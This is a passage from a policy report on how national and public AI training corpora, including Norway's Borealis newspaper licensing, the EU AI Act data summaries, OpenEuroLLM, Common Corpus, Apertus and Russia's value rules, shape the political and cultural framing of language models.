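Anyone can download the resulting models, use them commercially and adapt them under the National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026). Users must obey the law and may not use the names of the library or the publishers to promote adapted models. They may not intentionally recreate training text or run a service whose main purpose is to replace the licensed newspapers, for example by summarising their articles. They must also pass these restrictions on to anyone they give the model or a version of it.

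Publishers in the agreement are exempt from the ban on replacement services unless they withdraw, which gives them another reason to leave their articles in the corpus. A Norwegian newspaper group may therefore build a news chatbot on the library's model, while a start-up first needs a deal with the publishers.

The ban on recreating training text protects authors, but it could hinder audits. Waight and colleagues looked for state media in the training data of commercial models by having the models complete distinctive phrases. Using this method on the library's models would be an intentional attempt to recreate training text. The agreement lets the library share models with research institutions for internal research without the licence terms, but this exception does not cover journalists or campaign groups.

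Outsiders may also struggle to find out which newspapers the library used. The National Library of Norway's *FAQ on the model license* (2026) refers to a list of the licensed publications, but the June version has empty brackets where the link should be. Without the list, outsiders cannot check whether the library included the national, local, conservative and socialist press.

### Borealis

The library released its first Borealis models, adapted from Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family, on 26 May 2026. They come in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and each size has two versions (National Library of Norway, 2026). The "full" version was trained on about 10,000 more exercises than the "open" version. In these exercises, the model wrote headlines and opening paragraphs for newspaper articles.

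This pair comes close to the controlled comparison that researchers need, since the fine-tuning data are otherwise the same. The full models did slightly better on some measures. But training a model to write headlines teaches it journalistic style more than facts or opinions, and the library expected larger differences only after pretraining on the newspapers.

To shape the models' behavior, the team also wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question) and trained the models to act as if the prompt were always there. It then blended each retrained model with its earlier version to limit the loss of usefulness. The process made the models safer but, in most cases, slightly worse at other tasks.

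In August the library launched more models, and by then it had also used newspaper text in pretraining. Two ministers attended the launch and said Borealis was as much language policy as technology policy, according to Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026). Sigma2's chief executive said at the launch that a ninth-grader would soon be using a chatbot for homework, and that the chatbot should understand Norwegian schools. The corpus's framing could matter when a chatbot explains the welfare state or the Second World War to a pupil.

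A preview of Borealis 2 followed on 21 August. The library's AI laboratory, NbAiLab, lists the number of words from every source in the model's corpus, Aurora, on the model's page, *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*. This much detail is unusual for a model trained partly on licensed text. Aurora has 35.9 billion words, of which 78% come from three large collections of web pages and PDF files. Licensed newspapers supply 3.5 billion words, or about 10%. Their share of the text about Norwegian politics is presumably much higher, for the reason given in the worked example at the start of the report.

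The laboratory built Borealis from a version of Gemma 4 that Google had already trained to follow instructions. It continued pretraining the model on Aurora, then fine-tuned it on sample answers. Models that other companies built on Alibaba's Qwen inherited some of its framing of China, and Borealis may similarly inherit Google's choices about when to refuse or to give both sides. No published test separates Google's influence on the model from Norway's.

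The choice of base model is also slightly awkward legally. The agreement with Kopinor opens by describing generative AI from global technology companies as largely built on unlawful use of copyrighted works, but a later section excludes the earlier training of any base model from the agreement's scope. The library needs that exclusion to use Gemma, whose training data Google does not publish. The Mímir team had noted that warm-started models perform best but that nobody can fully audit them.

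### State websites, Nynorsk and Sámi

Another part of Aurora comes from state websites. Through the Målfrid project, the library crawls these sites for the ministry, in cooperation with the Language Council, to map how much Bokmål and Nynorsk the institutions use. The training corpus is a by-product of this mapping. The National Library of Norway's *Målfrid 2026* contains about 2.6 billion tokens from 720 domains, which the library crawled between December 2025 and January 2026. The crawler saved web pages, PDFs and word-processor files up to twelve levels deep on each site, and followed the sites' instructions to crawlers. The corpus includes text in Norwegian, English, and Northern, Lule and Southern Sámi.

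Anyone can download the official text under an open licence, but the newspaper corpus must stay with the library unless rights holders agree otherwise. A foreign company that wants to improve its model's Norwegian can therefore get official text for free but must negotiate for the journalism that scrutinises it. Official Norwegian text is rarely propaganda, because much of it is guidance, reports and statistics. But a welfare agency's page on disability benefit explains the rules as the agency applies them, and seldom includes the experience of people whose claims the agency rejected.

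The table compares newspapers in Aurora with state text, which consists of the Målfrid crawls, other government documents, parliamentary debates and laws. The shares are based on the laboratory's word counts from before it repeated any text.

| Language | Words in Aurora | Newspapers | State sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bokmål | 24.3 billion | 13.3% | 3.2% |
| Nynorsk | 1.1 billion | 28.6% | 6.4% |
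| Northern Sámi | 42.2 million | 0.06% | 4.8% |
| Southern Sámi | 2.5 million | 2.2% | 12.9% |
| Lule Sámi | 1.9 million | 0.1% | 11.0% |

To strengthen Nynorsk, the laboratory included every Nynorsk text ten times, which raised Nynorsk from 4% of the Norwegian text to 31%. Nynorsk news articles rose from 318 million words to 3.18 billion, almost as many as the 3.22 billion in Bokmål. People write Nynorsk mainly in western Norway, so the views of a local paper there on salmon farming or a new road tunnel may now carry ten times the weight of those in a similar article from Oslo. Probably no one intended this regional effect.

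Repetition can't help Sámi as much. The laboratory repeated the Northern Sámi text about three times and most of the smaller Sámi languages ten times, but together they still make up less than 0.5% of the final mixture. Brygfjeld concedes that some Sámi languages have too little digital text for training. The first Borealis models also did worse than NorMistral, another Norwegian model, on some Sámi tasks.

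### Who speaks for minorities

Aurora's Bokmål text has about four newspaper words for every word from the state, while its Northern Sámi text has 84 words from the state for every newspaper word. The Northern Sámi newspaper text totals 24,164 words, enough to fill about 80 short articles. A model trained on Aurora therefore answers political questions in Northern Sámi having learned from very little independent journalism in that language.

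Some of the state text may express Sámi rather than majority views, because the sources may include documents from the Sámi's own elected parliament. A quarter of the Northern Sámi words come from GiellaLT, a project that develops Sámi language technology. But agencies probably translated many of the other official pages from Norwegian, adding Sámi vocabulary while keeping their own point of view.

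Most text about the Sámi is presumably in Norwegian. If a company applies to build a wind farm on reindeer pasture, for example, the licensing agency publishes the application, an impact assessment and its decision, perhaps 500 pages in all. Newspapers might add a few dozen articles. The herders' objections appear as a summary in the assessment and as quotations in the news, but what they say to one another in private is not recorded. A model could learn every step of the dispute from these documents and still describe the pasture mainly as a site of conflicting interests. Old books may add a harsher slant, because many date from a period when the state tried to assimilate the Sámi.

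The agreement does little to correct this. None of the 23 organisations named in it is specifically Sámi, although some of their members may be. Kopinor's *Beregningsdokument for Kopiering fra digitale kilder i forvaltning og næringsliv 2025* (2025) shows that a different licence, for digital copying in offices, reserves 1% of the Norwegian share for the Sámi rights organisation Sámikopiija. The AI agreement contains no such provision. Kopinor could still set money aside when it distributes the fee, but this would pay Sámi writers for existing text, whereas commissioning work from them would produce new text on subjects they could choose.

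Aurora has no section for Polish, Somali or Urdu, although journalists and officials write a great deal about immigrants in Norwegian. It does have 13 million words labelled as Old Norse, which the laboratory repeated ten times, making the total almost as large as that for Northern Sámi. The model can still write Polish because of Google's training, but most of what it learned from the Norwegian corpus about Poles in Norway was written by other people. This fits poorly with the library's strategy, which commits it to trying to reflect the diversity of Norway's population.

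### The case for a library, and the objections

The library is well suited to curating a corpus mainly because it doesn't select what it collects. As a legal-deposit institution, it takes in government reports, opposition pamphlets and newspapers that criticize both. A corpus built from this collection starts out much broader than one built from Party newspapers, and it includes decades of text that never appeared online. The Mímir team suggested using the library's catalogue records to choose texts for particular skills, and an auditor could use the same records to compare regions, periods or publishers.

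Brygfjeld also argues that models trained mainly on English text will reflect English-speaking cultures, and that depending completely on distant companies may be too risky for a country. He cites DeepSeek's treatment of Chinese politics as an example of a service that adapts to political conditions. That example could also make Norwegians worry about a model from their own government.

A training corpus may not be neutral even if the library collects publications neutrally. The library must accept every publication, but it does not have to train on all of them, and the agreement lets it choose which newspapers to use. Legal deposit also leaves out unpublished writing, such as citizens' letters to a minister.

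Cost is a fair objection, though the sums are small for a state. The annual fee works out at about 13 kroner for every 1,000 newspaper words in Aurora:

45 million ÷ 3.54 million thousands of words ≈ 12.7 kroner

It is not known whether the text is worth that much. Mímir found the least benefit with warm-started models, and the library has not published a comparison of Borealis 2 with a version trained on Aurora without the newspapers. That comparison would show what the money buys and, if it included questions about politics and culture, whether the newspapers change more than style.

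The models are also small. Sigma2 accepts that they cannot compete in size with the largest international ones, but argues that a specialised model can beat a much larger one in its own field, such as Norwegian healthcare. This is plausible for a hospital or a school, but matters less to the general public, who can use stronger foreign chatbots. If few people use Borealis, the corpus will have little influence on what Norwegians read, however carefully the library assembled it. The state could instead encourage foreign developers to license the newspapers. The agreement allows this, since the library will help deliver the data to any company that gets the publishers' permission.

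The library's independence is harder to assess. It is an administrative body under the culture ministry and must follow the goals and requirements in the ministry's annual letter. In the 2026 letter, the ministry tells the library to train Norwegian and Sámi models and to buy access to newspapers. The ministry names no texts or opinions that the models must contain, but it describes democracy, freedom of expression and community as values that cultural policy should support, and asks the library to see its work in light of the government's overall goals. Few Norwegians would object to those values, but a later government could use the annual letter to make more partisan requests.

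The ministry would find it difficult to order the library to drop a newspaper, because it always gives its instructions in writing and the order would leave a record. The agreement with the publishers lets the library choose which publications to use, but this protects the library only from the publishers and not from the ministry, which did not sign it. The ministry could interfere more easily through funding. After 2026 the agreement runs for one calendar year at a time, and either side can end it from January 2028. If it ended, the models that the library has already released would remain available, but they would contain no newspaper text from after the last cutoff.

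## Europe's disclosure rules and publicly funded models

European Union law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a description of their training data, but no EU rule specifies which political or cultural views the data should contain. The EU also funds models and corpora, whose developers have chosen text mainly for its language, quality and legal status.

### The copyright policy and the public summary

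The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based (text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). DeepSeek and OpenAI therefore have the same duties as the French company Mistral.

Article 53 of the Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets them mine text for data unless the owner has opted out. It also requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training, even if their model is free and open-source.

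The summary must follow a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers pretraining and post-training, but not documents that a model only retrieves when it answers. Developers must publish it by the time they put the model on the market, and update it if they train the model further.

| Part of the template | What the developer must disclose | What can stay hidden |
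|---|---|---|
| Overall data | One of three size ranges, the languages and the types of text | Share of each language or type |
| Public datasets | Names of those above 3% of the public data used | Names of the smaller ones |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Publishers and titles |
| The developer's own crawls | Crawlers, dates, types of site and the top 10% of web domains | Amount of text from each domain |
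| User data | Which of its services supplied data | The conversations themselves |
| Synthetic data | Models that generated it | Amount and instructions |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | How it selected the remaining data |

### What the summary reveals about values

The list of web domains is the most useful part for studying values. A large company that crawled 2 million domains would have to name the 200,000 that supplied the most content. A researcher could count the state-controlled and independent news outlets among them, but could not tell how much text each supplied. Small companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

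The domain list covers only what a developer crawled itself or had others crawl for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that relies on it can name it without listing any domains. Domain names also show only part of a government's influence, since most of the official Chinese text that Waight and colleagues found was not on known government or news sites.

A small public dataset may not appear by name at all. If a developer uses 10 trillion tokens of public text, the 3% threshold is:

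0.03 × 10 trillion = 300 billion tokens

That is six times the size of the Chinese Basic AI Corpus. The developer could disclose a public dataset of that size by giving a general description of its content, language and dates.

Licensed text is even harder to assess. A model trained on a socialist newspaper and one trained on a conservative newspaper could have identical entries, since developers don't have to name the publishers. The newspapers that Norway's national library pays for would appear only as two ticked boxes.

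The template also leaves out most filtering. It covers the removal of content that is illegal in the EU, but not what the Commission calls "data selection practices". If a Chinese developer deleted criticism of the Communist Party to meet China's data standards, the section on illegal content would not apply, because such criticism is legal in Europe. A developer that uses only part of a large public dataset must describe its general approach to choosing that part, but "filtered for quality and safety" would probably be enough.

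The summary's size ranges are too broad to distinguish between very different corpora. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both the Norwegian corpus Aurora, with 36 billion words, and Olmo 3's 5.93-trillion-token mixture. The European Commission also explicitly lets developers keep the exact data mixture secret. Two models could therefore have learned about politics from very different amounts of state text and still have nearly identical summaries.

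The template is better at showing which models influenced one another. Developers must name any general-purpose model on the market that they used to write synthetic text. A company that becomes responsible for a model by modifying it must name the original, but only has to describe the data it added. A customer could learn that a European chatbot is built on Alibaba's Qwen, but would depend on Alibaba's own summary to learn what data Qwen was trained on.

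The Commission justifies these limits as protecting trade secrets, and the Act says the summary should be comprehensive in scope instead of technically detailed. This is a reasonable compromise for copyright owners, who mainly want to know whether a developer used their work. It works less well for someone studying political slant, who needs to know how much of each kind of text the model learned from.

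### No required viewpoint

Under the template, developers report the languages of the data and, where the information is readily available, its national, regional or demographic features. Neither Article 53 nor the template requires a corpus to reflect particular views or a particular culture. The Commission hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to assess the diversity of its data and, where appropriate, take steps to protect linguistic and cultural diversity, but it does not require the original developer to make the data diverse.

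The Act has stricter data rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 10 requires their training data to be sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and developers must check it for biases likely to lead to discrimination. A recruitment tool should therefore work as well for women as for men, but it doesn't have to favour any national culture.

Removing illegal content could also affect the politics of a corpus, but much less than China's rules do. The Commission calls such filtering "advisable" when the data are likely to contain illegal material, such as child abuse images, terrorist content or unauthorised copyrighted works. Developers following this advice can still keep accurate accounts of a government's failures, although such accounts could fall under China's ban on harming the national image.

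### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of new models have had to publish a summary since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot supply the information. Some widely used models may therefore still have no summary.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models, order changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission also announced channels for complaints and whistleblowers in its statement *Commission starts enforcing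 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template correctly. It does not check individual works, and it has no power under Article 53 to object to a corpus because of its political slant. A developer with a very one-sided corpus could comply fully by publishing an accurate summary of it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postpones the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The summary and copyright policy requirements and their deadlines are unchanged. Companies can sign codes of practice to help show that they comply, and the Commission must now publish its assessment of whether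 these codes are adequate.

### What OpenEuroLLM means by European values

The EU has more direct influence over the corpora it pays for. Its best-known language model project, OpenEuroLLM, has 20 partners, a budget of €37.4 million and funding from the Digital Europe Programme, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by an American chip company, co-leads it.

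The EU's Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform says on its web page *OpenEuroLLM* that the project's models will be trained "in alignment with European values and regulations". OpenEuroLLM's own *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* is more specific. It says the models should be open, comply with EU rules, and preserve linguistic and cultural diversity. The project also wants more tests of safety and of alignment with the AI Act.

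In these documents, European values seem to concern mainly how a model is made and which languages it covers. The EU's founding treaty lists different values, including human dignity, democracy, equality and the rule of law. To test a model against those, researchers would have to ask it about subjects such as judicial independence or minority rights, and a fully open model that covers every EU language could still do badly on such a test.

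OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes MixtureVitae, a large dataset of permissively licensed text that the project helped build. Models trained on it matched or beat those trained on well-known datasets with looser legal standards, and did especially well at mathematics and code. This is evidence that developers can get good performance from text with clear permission, but mathematics and code results don't measure a model's views on institutions such as the European Court of Human Rights.

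The project and its partner EuroLLM created a large synthetic dataset for languages with little text, such as Maltese. Synthetic text can teach a model more Maltese grammar and vocabulary, but as with Japanese, the opinions in it may come from the model that generated it or from the foreign pages it was based on.

OpenEuroLLM has also released small reference models in various languages, each with 2 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Because their designs are similar, researchers could use them to compare how training on different languages' web text, such as Polish and French, affects how a model continues sentences about the EU. However, models this small might not answer complicated questions coherently.

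### Prelude and its 80% English corpus

OpenEuroLLM released its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 2 December 2026. The model has about 9 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens using the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, lists the training data, code, logs, test results and intermediate versions of the model as released under an open licence. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reported two days later that the project was still preparing to publish the data from the final phase.

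That gap matters because late training data can have a disproportionate effect, as Tice and colleagues found. Until the project publishes the data from the final phase, outsiders can see most of Prelude's training text but may be missing some of the most influential parts.

A project page describes the corpus as having "a European soul". It covers 36 languages, including all the official and co-official languages of the EU, but about 80% of it is English, according to OpenEuroLLM. The English figure presumably includes the code and mathematics, since English and "other languages" add up to 100%. The remaining 20% gives the other 35 languages an average of:

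(0.20 × 10 trillion) ÷ 35 ≈ 57 billion tokens

Large languages probably have far more than this and small ones far less. Much of the English text presumably comes from the United States, so Prelude may have learned a good deal about European politics from American pages. Using so much English was practical, because trillions of tokens are far easier to find in English than in any other language. But apart from the languages it covers, the mixture does not seem distinctly European.

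Prelude has not yet been trained to follow instructions or behave safely. Its output can therefore show what it learned from the corpus, before a developer has chosen when it should refuse or give both sides. A researcher could give it unfinished sentences about migration in several languages, then search the published data for text that explains how it completes them.

### Other EU models and the institutions' own text

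The EU also funded EuroLLM through its Horizon Europe research programme, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM*. The University of Edinburgh says the aim is a model suited to Europe's "linguistic and cultural diversity", covering the 24 official EU languages and 11 others. The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) announces the release of the web text used in pretraining (EuroWeb) and a collection of sample instructions and answers. OpenEuroLLM's catalogue of training data should make such collections easier to reuse, since the project has put copies on several European supercomputers.

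The clearest case of the EU supplying official training text is the EU Institutional LLM, a model from the Commission's translation department. Slator (2026) reports that the department released it in July 2026 after training it on multilingual data from the EU institutions. It builds on the open model Mixtral and is meant to handle EU terminology and subjects better.

Training on official text suits translators and civil servants, who need, for example, the correct Latvian name of a regulation. The Commission also recommends the model to small businesses, academics and non-governmental organisations, some of which campaign against EU policies. If a user asks why farmers oppose a pesticide rule, the model might produce the Commission's reasons for the rule more fluently than the farmers' objections. If the corpus contains parliamentary debates, they would help to balance this, since they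 include the EU's critics. Comparing the model's answers with those of the original Mixtral could show how much the institutions' text changed them.

A much larger model may follow. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*, the Commission has chosen a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters. Its developers will need far more text than the EU institutions have written, so they will have to decide how much to take from web crawls and how much to buy.

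### What a corpus loses without copyrighted text

Common Corpus is a training dataset that excludes all text without a clear licence. Pleias, a company in Paris, built it with support from the French culture ministry, according to Walled Culture's *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global* (2026). *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 1.9986 trillion tokens, all in the public domain or under open licences. An update brought the dataset to about 2.27 trillion tokens and added more text from Asia, Africa and Brazil.

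Common Corpus is very different from an ordinary web crawl. When the team compared it with the 1,000 largest sites in the web corpus FineWeb, the two overlapped in less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names. Even when both drew on the same site, Common Corpus often had the full PDFs of scientific papers, while FineWeb had only the web pages with their abstracts.

Copyright affects which periods the corpus covers. Many of its books and newspapers date from the 18th and 19th centuries, while most of its scientific papers and code are recent. EU copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, so a novel published in 1950 by an author who died in 2000 is protected until the end of 2070. Much 20th-century literature is therefore missing unless its owners have released it.

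A model trained only on this corpus might therefore learn about French rule in Algeria from 19th-century newspapers, written for French readers during the conquest, and from recent open-access history articles. The corpus would contain few novels, memoirs and newspaper reports from the 1954–1962 war of independence, because most are still in copyright. The model could learn the dates and causes of the war but little about how people on either side described it at the time.

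The rule also changes the kinds of writing in the corpus. One of its six collections holds financial, legal and administrative documents:

407 billion ÷ 1,998.6 billion ≈ 20%

It includes 1.36 million PDFs from the French financial regulator and the World Trade Organization. Other collections cover science, computer code, cultural heritage, structured facts and openly licensed websites. Recent newspapers, magazines and commercial novels are largely absent because their publishers rarely give them away.

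Because the corpus's builders chose text by licence, most of its recent text comes from people who can afford to publish for free or are required to. Civil servants, scientists and companies filing accounts are well represented. Columnists who attack the government and novelists who write about unemployment are more likely to be published by companies that charge for access. The corpus therefore probably leans towards official and expert accounts of recent events, even though its builders did not select text by opinion.

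The old text has a different slant, since nineteenth-century newspapers often treat empire as natural and women's political rights as a novelty. Langlais and colleagues filtered the public-domain text for toxicity, which should remove open abuse but may let through a polite article on the benefits of colonial rule. The two small models they trained on the corpus performed about as well as others of their size. These tests measured ability, so the corpus's effect on the models' political and social attitudes is unknown.

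This would not be difficult to study, because Common Corpus records the licence, language and often the date of each document. Researchers could train one small model on text from before 1914 and another on the same amount of text from after 2000, then compare the models' answers on marriage, empire and religion. A developer could also reduce the slant by adding modern text, but would have to use a web crawl with less certain rights or pay for a licence.

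### Apertus and retroactive opt-outs

Switzerland is outside the EU, but the makers of its public model Apertus designed it to comply with the AI Act. The federal institutes of technology in Lausanne and Zurich and the national supercomputing centre trained versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The training corpus has 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English, according to Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*.

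Website owners can tell crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. Most developers who respect these files use the version in place when the crawler visited. The Apertus team instead collected the files in January 2025 and applied them to everything crawled since 2013. It checked the one million English domains and one million non-English domains that supplied the most text, and kept the text of any site whose file it could not find.

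Honoring opt-outs removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. Apertus still matched or beat some open-weight models on multilingual tests, but those models differ from it in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the opt-outs' effect on performance.

The loss of 8% is also an average that can hide much larger losses of particular kinds of text. Langlais and colleagues cite research showing that restrictions on crawlers disproportionately affect well-maintained, high-quality sources. Suppose that 4 million of 100 million English documents are news articles, and that opt-outs remove 8 million documents, including half of the news. The share of news then falls from 4% to:

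2 ÷ (100 − 8) ≈ 2.2%

A language model trained on the remaining 2 million articles could learn a considerably different picture of politics, depending on which newspapers opted out. When opt-outs apply retroactively, a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 also has its reports from 2013 removed from the corpus. This could extend the imbalance that Li and colleagues found between independent and state-controlled news to earlier years.

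There is still a strong case for applying later opt-outs to older work. Owners who published in 2013 could not have known that companies would train language models on their work, so an opt-out made once they knew is better evidence of what they want. Norway keeps more journalism in a corpus by paying publishers, but paying for news in 1,811 languages would be much harder.

### What the other filters removed

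Opt-outs account for only a small part of what the Apertus team left out. The table gives the share that each step removed from the text it applied to.

| Filter | What it removed |
|---|---|
| Opt-outs | About 8% of English tokens and 4% of others |
| Toxicity | The 5% of documents with the highest scores in each of nine languages |
| Quality, in the larger languages | About two-thirds at first, and 90% in a later stage |

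The quality filter therefore shaped the model's training data in languages such as German or French much more than the law did. It favours "structured and knowledge-rich content", so an encyclopedia article is more likely to be kept than an angry post about rent. The team did not apply this filter to languages outside the 20 largest, because those languages have too little text to spare. The model may therefore learn about life in Germany from the third of German pages that passed the filter, and about life in small language communities from nearly everything they put online.

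The toxicity filter also involves political choices, though they are easy to defend. The team trained a classifier for each language on examples labelled for racism, sexism, religious prejudice, prejudice against disabled people, and violence. The filter always removes the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language, so a language with little abuse loses as large a share as one with a lot. Some accounts of persecution may also score highly because they quote the abuse they describe.

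All these steps are public. The team released the classifiers and the scripts for rebuilding the corpus, so a researcher can switch off one filter and see which newspapers, religions or political subjects reappear. Outside researchers can't do this with NICT's Japanese web pages because the detailed selection criteria remain secret.

The team also trained the model with the Goldfish objective, which ignores a small share of the tokens in each text so that the model cannot learn long passages word for word. The method excluded about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens from learning, and it prevented memorization even of passages that appeared 128 times. This protects copyright owners, but it would hinder the phrase-completion test that Waight and colleagues used to detect state media. With Apertus, researchers can search the corpus directly instead.

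### A charter added after pretraining

Apertus is a national model trained without a specially compiled national corpus. Its technical report lists possible Swiss data that the team did not use in pretraining. Most of the model's specifically Swiss features come from post-training, when the team added sample answers in Romansh, the least spoken of the country's four national languages, and a written statement of values called the Swiss AI Charter.

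The team handled controversial topics separately from ordinary ones when it trained the model to prefer some answers over others. It developed a classifier for ideologically sensitive material and published it with the charter and the chatbot's system prompt. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also derived a "constitutional harms test", which covers risks such as enabling discrimination and undermining humanitarian or international efforts. Humanitarian efforts are an obvious subject for developers in Switzerland, where the Red Cross began, but developers elsewhere might have left them out.

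A written charter makes it easier to argue about a model's values. A Swiss citizen who thinks the charter gives too much weight to one principle can point to the sentence and propose another. It would be much harder to object to the values in 15 trillion tokens of web text, because nobody wrote those values down or agreed on them. The developers can also revise a charter and repeat post-training without paying for pretraining again.

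Like other post-training, the charter has less influence on how the model handles subjects that the developers did not think to cover. It records what the developers intended, and the model may behave differently. The team released versions of Apertus from before and after post-training, so researchers can ask both the same questions and measure how their answers differ.

### Is a lawful and open corpus enough?

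Supporters of these projects sometimes treat openness and legality as enough for trust. OpenEuroLLM (2025) argued that open models, which countries and companies can adapt and control themselves, ensure "transparency and trustworthiness". According to the Common Corpus press release, quoted by Walled Culture, the collection goes beyond what even the strictest regulations on training data require. Common Corpus may well exceed the AI Act's requirements, but the Act sets no standard for political balance.

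Following the law can itself slant a corpus, because licences make official text easier to use than journalism, and opt-outs may remove more independent news than state media.

The best argument for an open corpus is that outsiders can examine and correct it. Waight and colleagues could search CulturaX for Chinese state media because it was public, and Ceron and colleagues could compare the opinions in Olmo 3's answers with its training documents because the Allen Institute had released both the model and the documents. When a corpus is closed, researchers have to infer its contents from the model's answers or from a summary like the one the AI Act requires.

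Examining a training corpus takes money and skill, though. Nobody can read 15 trillion tokens, so researchers depend on samples and classifiers that may themselves be biased. They also need to know how a given imbalance in the data affects a model. Testing this by training another 70-billion-parameter Apertus would be extremely expensive, since the original used up to 4,096 processors at once. It would be cheaper to take one of the intermediate versions that Apertus and Prelude provide, continue pretraining it on different data mixtures, and compare the results.

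Some governments will also be reluctant to publish. Lu and colleagues, one of whom co-leads Apertus, warn that releasing pretraining data can undermine the unique advantage of a country's models. They also note that a government that builds a model from scratch can control the values in it. A government that wants to do so quietly has a reason to keep the corpus closed.

Legality helps keep a corpus open. Langlais and colleagues describe how copyright complaints led to the removal of Books3, a collection of books used to train many models, and of the Dutch model GEITje. Once such material is gone, other researchers cannot repeat the work that relied on it. A corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text is much less likely to be removed this way.

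But the text that is safest to publish leaves out most modern journalism and literature, and licensed newspaper text like Norway's generally has to stay private. Developers could publish everything they legally can and let independent researchers inspect the rest under supervision. They could also publish the number of words from each newspaper, which would show the balance of a licensed corpus without releasing any articles.

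## Value requirements in Russia, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States

A Russian law makes official recognition of a language model depend on "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", whereas the EU's AI Act sets no standard for a model's political views. The US government requires the models its agencies buy to be politically neutral. Taiwan and South Korea mainly supply developers with text, money and computing power.

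### Russia's sovereign and national models

Russia's lower house passed the law on 8 July 2026. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) reported that President Vladimir Putin signed it on 26 July. The law covers "large foundation models", which are general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. According to the State Duma's notice (2026), it is a framework to which the government must add detailed rules. The speaker promised that parliament would return to its main provisions before the end of the year.

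The law creates two categories of model, sovereign and national. For both, the developer must be Russian, and the model must run in Russian-owned data centres inside the country and pass an official check for compliance with the law and traditional values. *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), by the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group, sets out how the categories differ.

| | Sovereign model | National model |
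|---|---|---|
| Control | Russian developer at every stage | Russian developer sets the essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | Not allowed | Allowed under an open-source licence |
| Reproducibility | Developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including training | No such rule |

Developers do not have to seek either status, and the law does not ban foreign models (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). But developers with the status get access to state data for training, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026), and the government may reserve its own information systems and other sensitive sectors for approved models. In August, the business broadcaster BFM.ru (2026), citing the newspaper Vedomosti, described the values check as voluntary but as the way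 to get state support and public contracts. A company that hopes to sell to ministries therefore probably can't ignore the check.

Approved developers in Russia may also train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent, whereas Norway pays its newspapers for this use. The developer must have lawfully acquired a copy, or the work must be publicly available without technical restrictions, according to the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). The exemption makes free text easier to use than text behind a paywall, so it probably favours state news agencies over subscription newspapers. It is unclear whether the exemption covers sites that the Russian authorities have blocked but that anyone abroad can read.

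Much of this is not yet in force, and some of what officials have announced has no legal effect at all.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General provisions of the law | In force since 1 September 2026 |
| The two categories, the values requirement and the copyright exemption | Adopted, in force from 1 March 2027 |
| Procedure for checking values | Draft, proposed for 1 March 2027 |
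| Compulsory use of approved models | Power granted; models already in use exempt until 1 September 2032 |
| Penalties | None set when the law was adopted |
| Joint Russian and Belarusian model based on "traditional values" | Plan announced by an official in July 2025 |

The joint Russian-Belarusian model comes from remarks by Sergei Glazyev, who heads the secretariat of the two countries' union. In The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus to Develop AI Rooted in 'Traditional Values'* (2025), he warns that foreign models leave young people open to manipulation. Putin similarly said in November 2026 that a model trained on "alien values" passes them on to its users without their noticing. Both were only speeches, but Putin's describes the purpose of the law well.

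### From Russian data to Russian answers

An earlier version of the bill regulated the training itself. It required sovereign models to be trained on datasets formed on Russian territory and then fine-tuned to reinforce traditional values, according to *Punished for a Prompt* from T-invariant, a site that covers science and politics. T-invariant pointed out that developers would still need foreign data, since a scientific model trained without the international archives of research papers would be useless. Developers would therefore have done the final assembly of the dataset and the training in Russia under state oversight, wherever the text came from.

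Meduza (2026) reported that Russia's bill was revised in June to allow training on non-Russian data and to drop a separate category of "trusted" models, but that it kept the values requirement. Under the revised bill, a developer could pretrain a model mostly on English web pages as long as the finished model met that requirement. China's data standards, by contrast, specify which text companies must discard before training.

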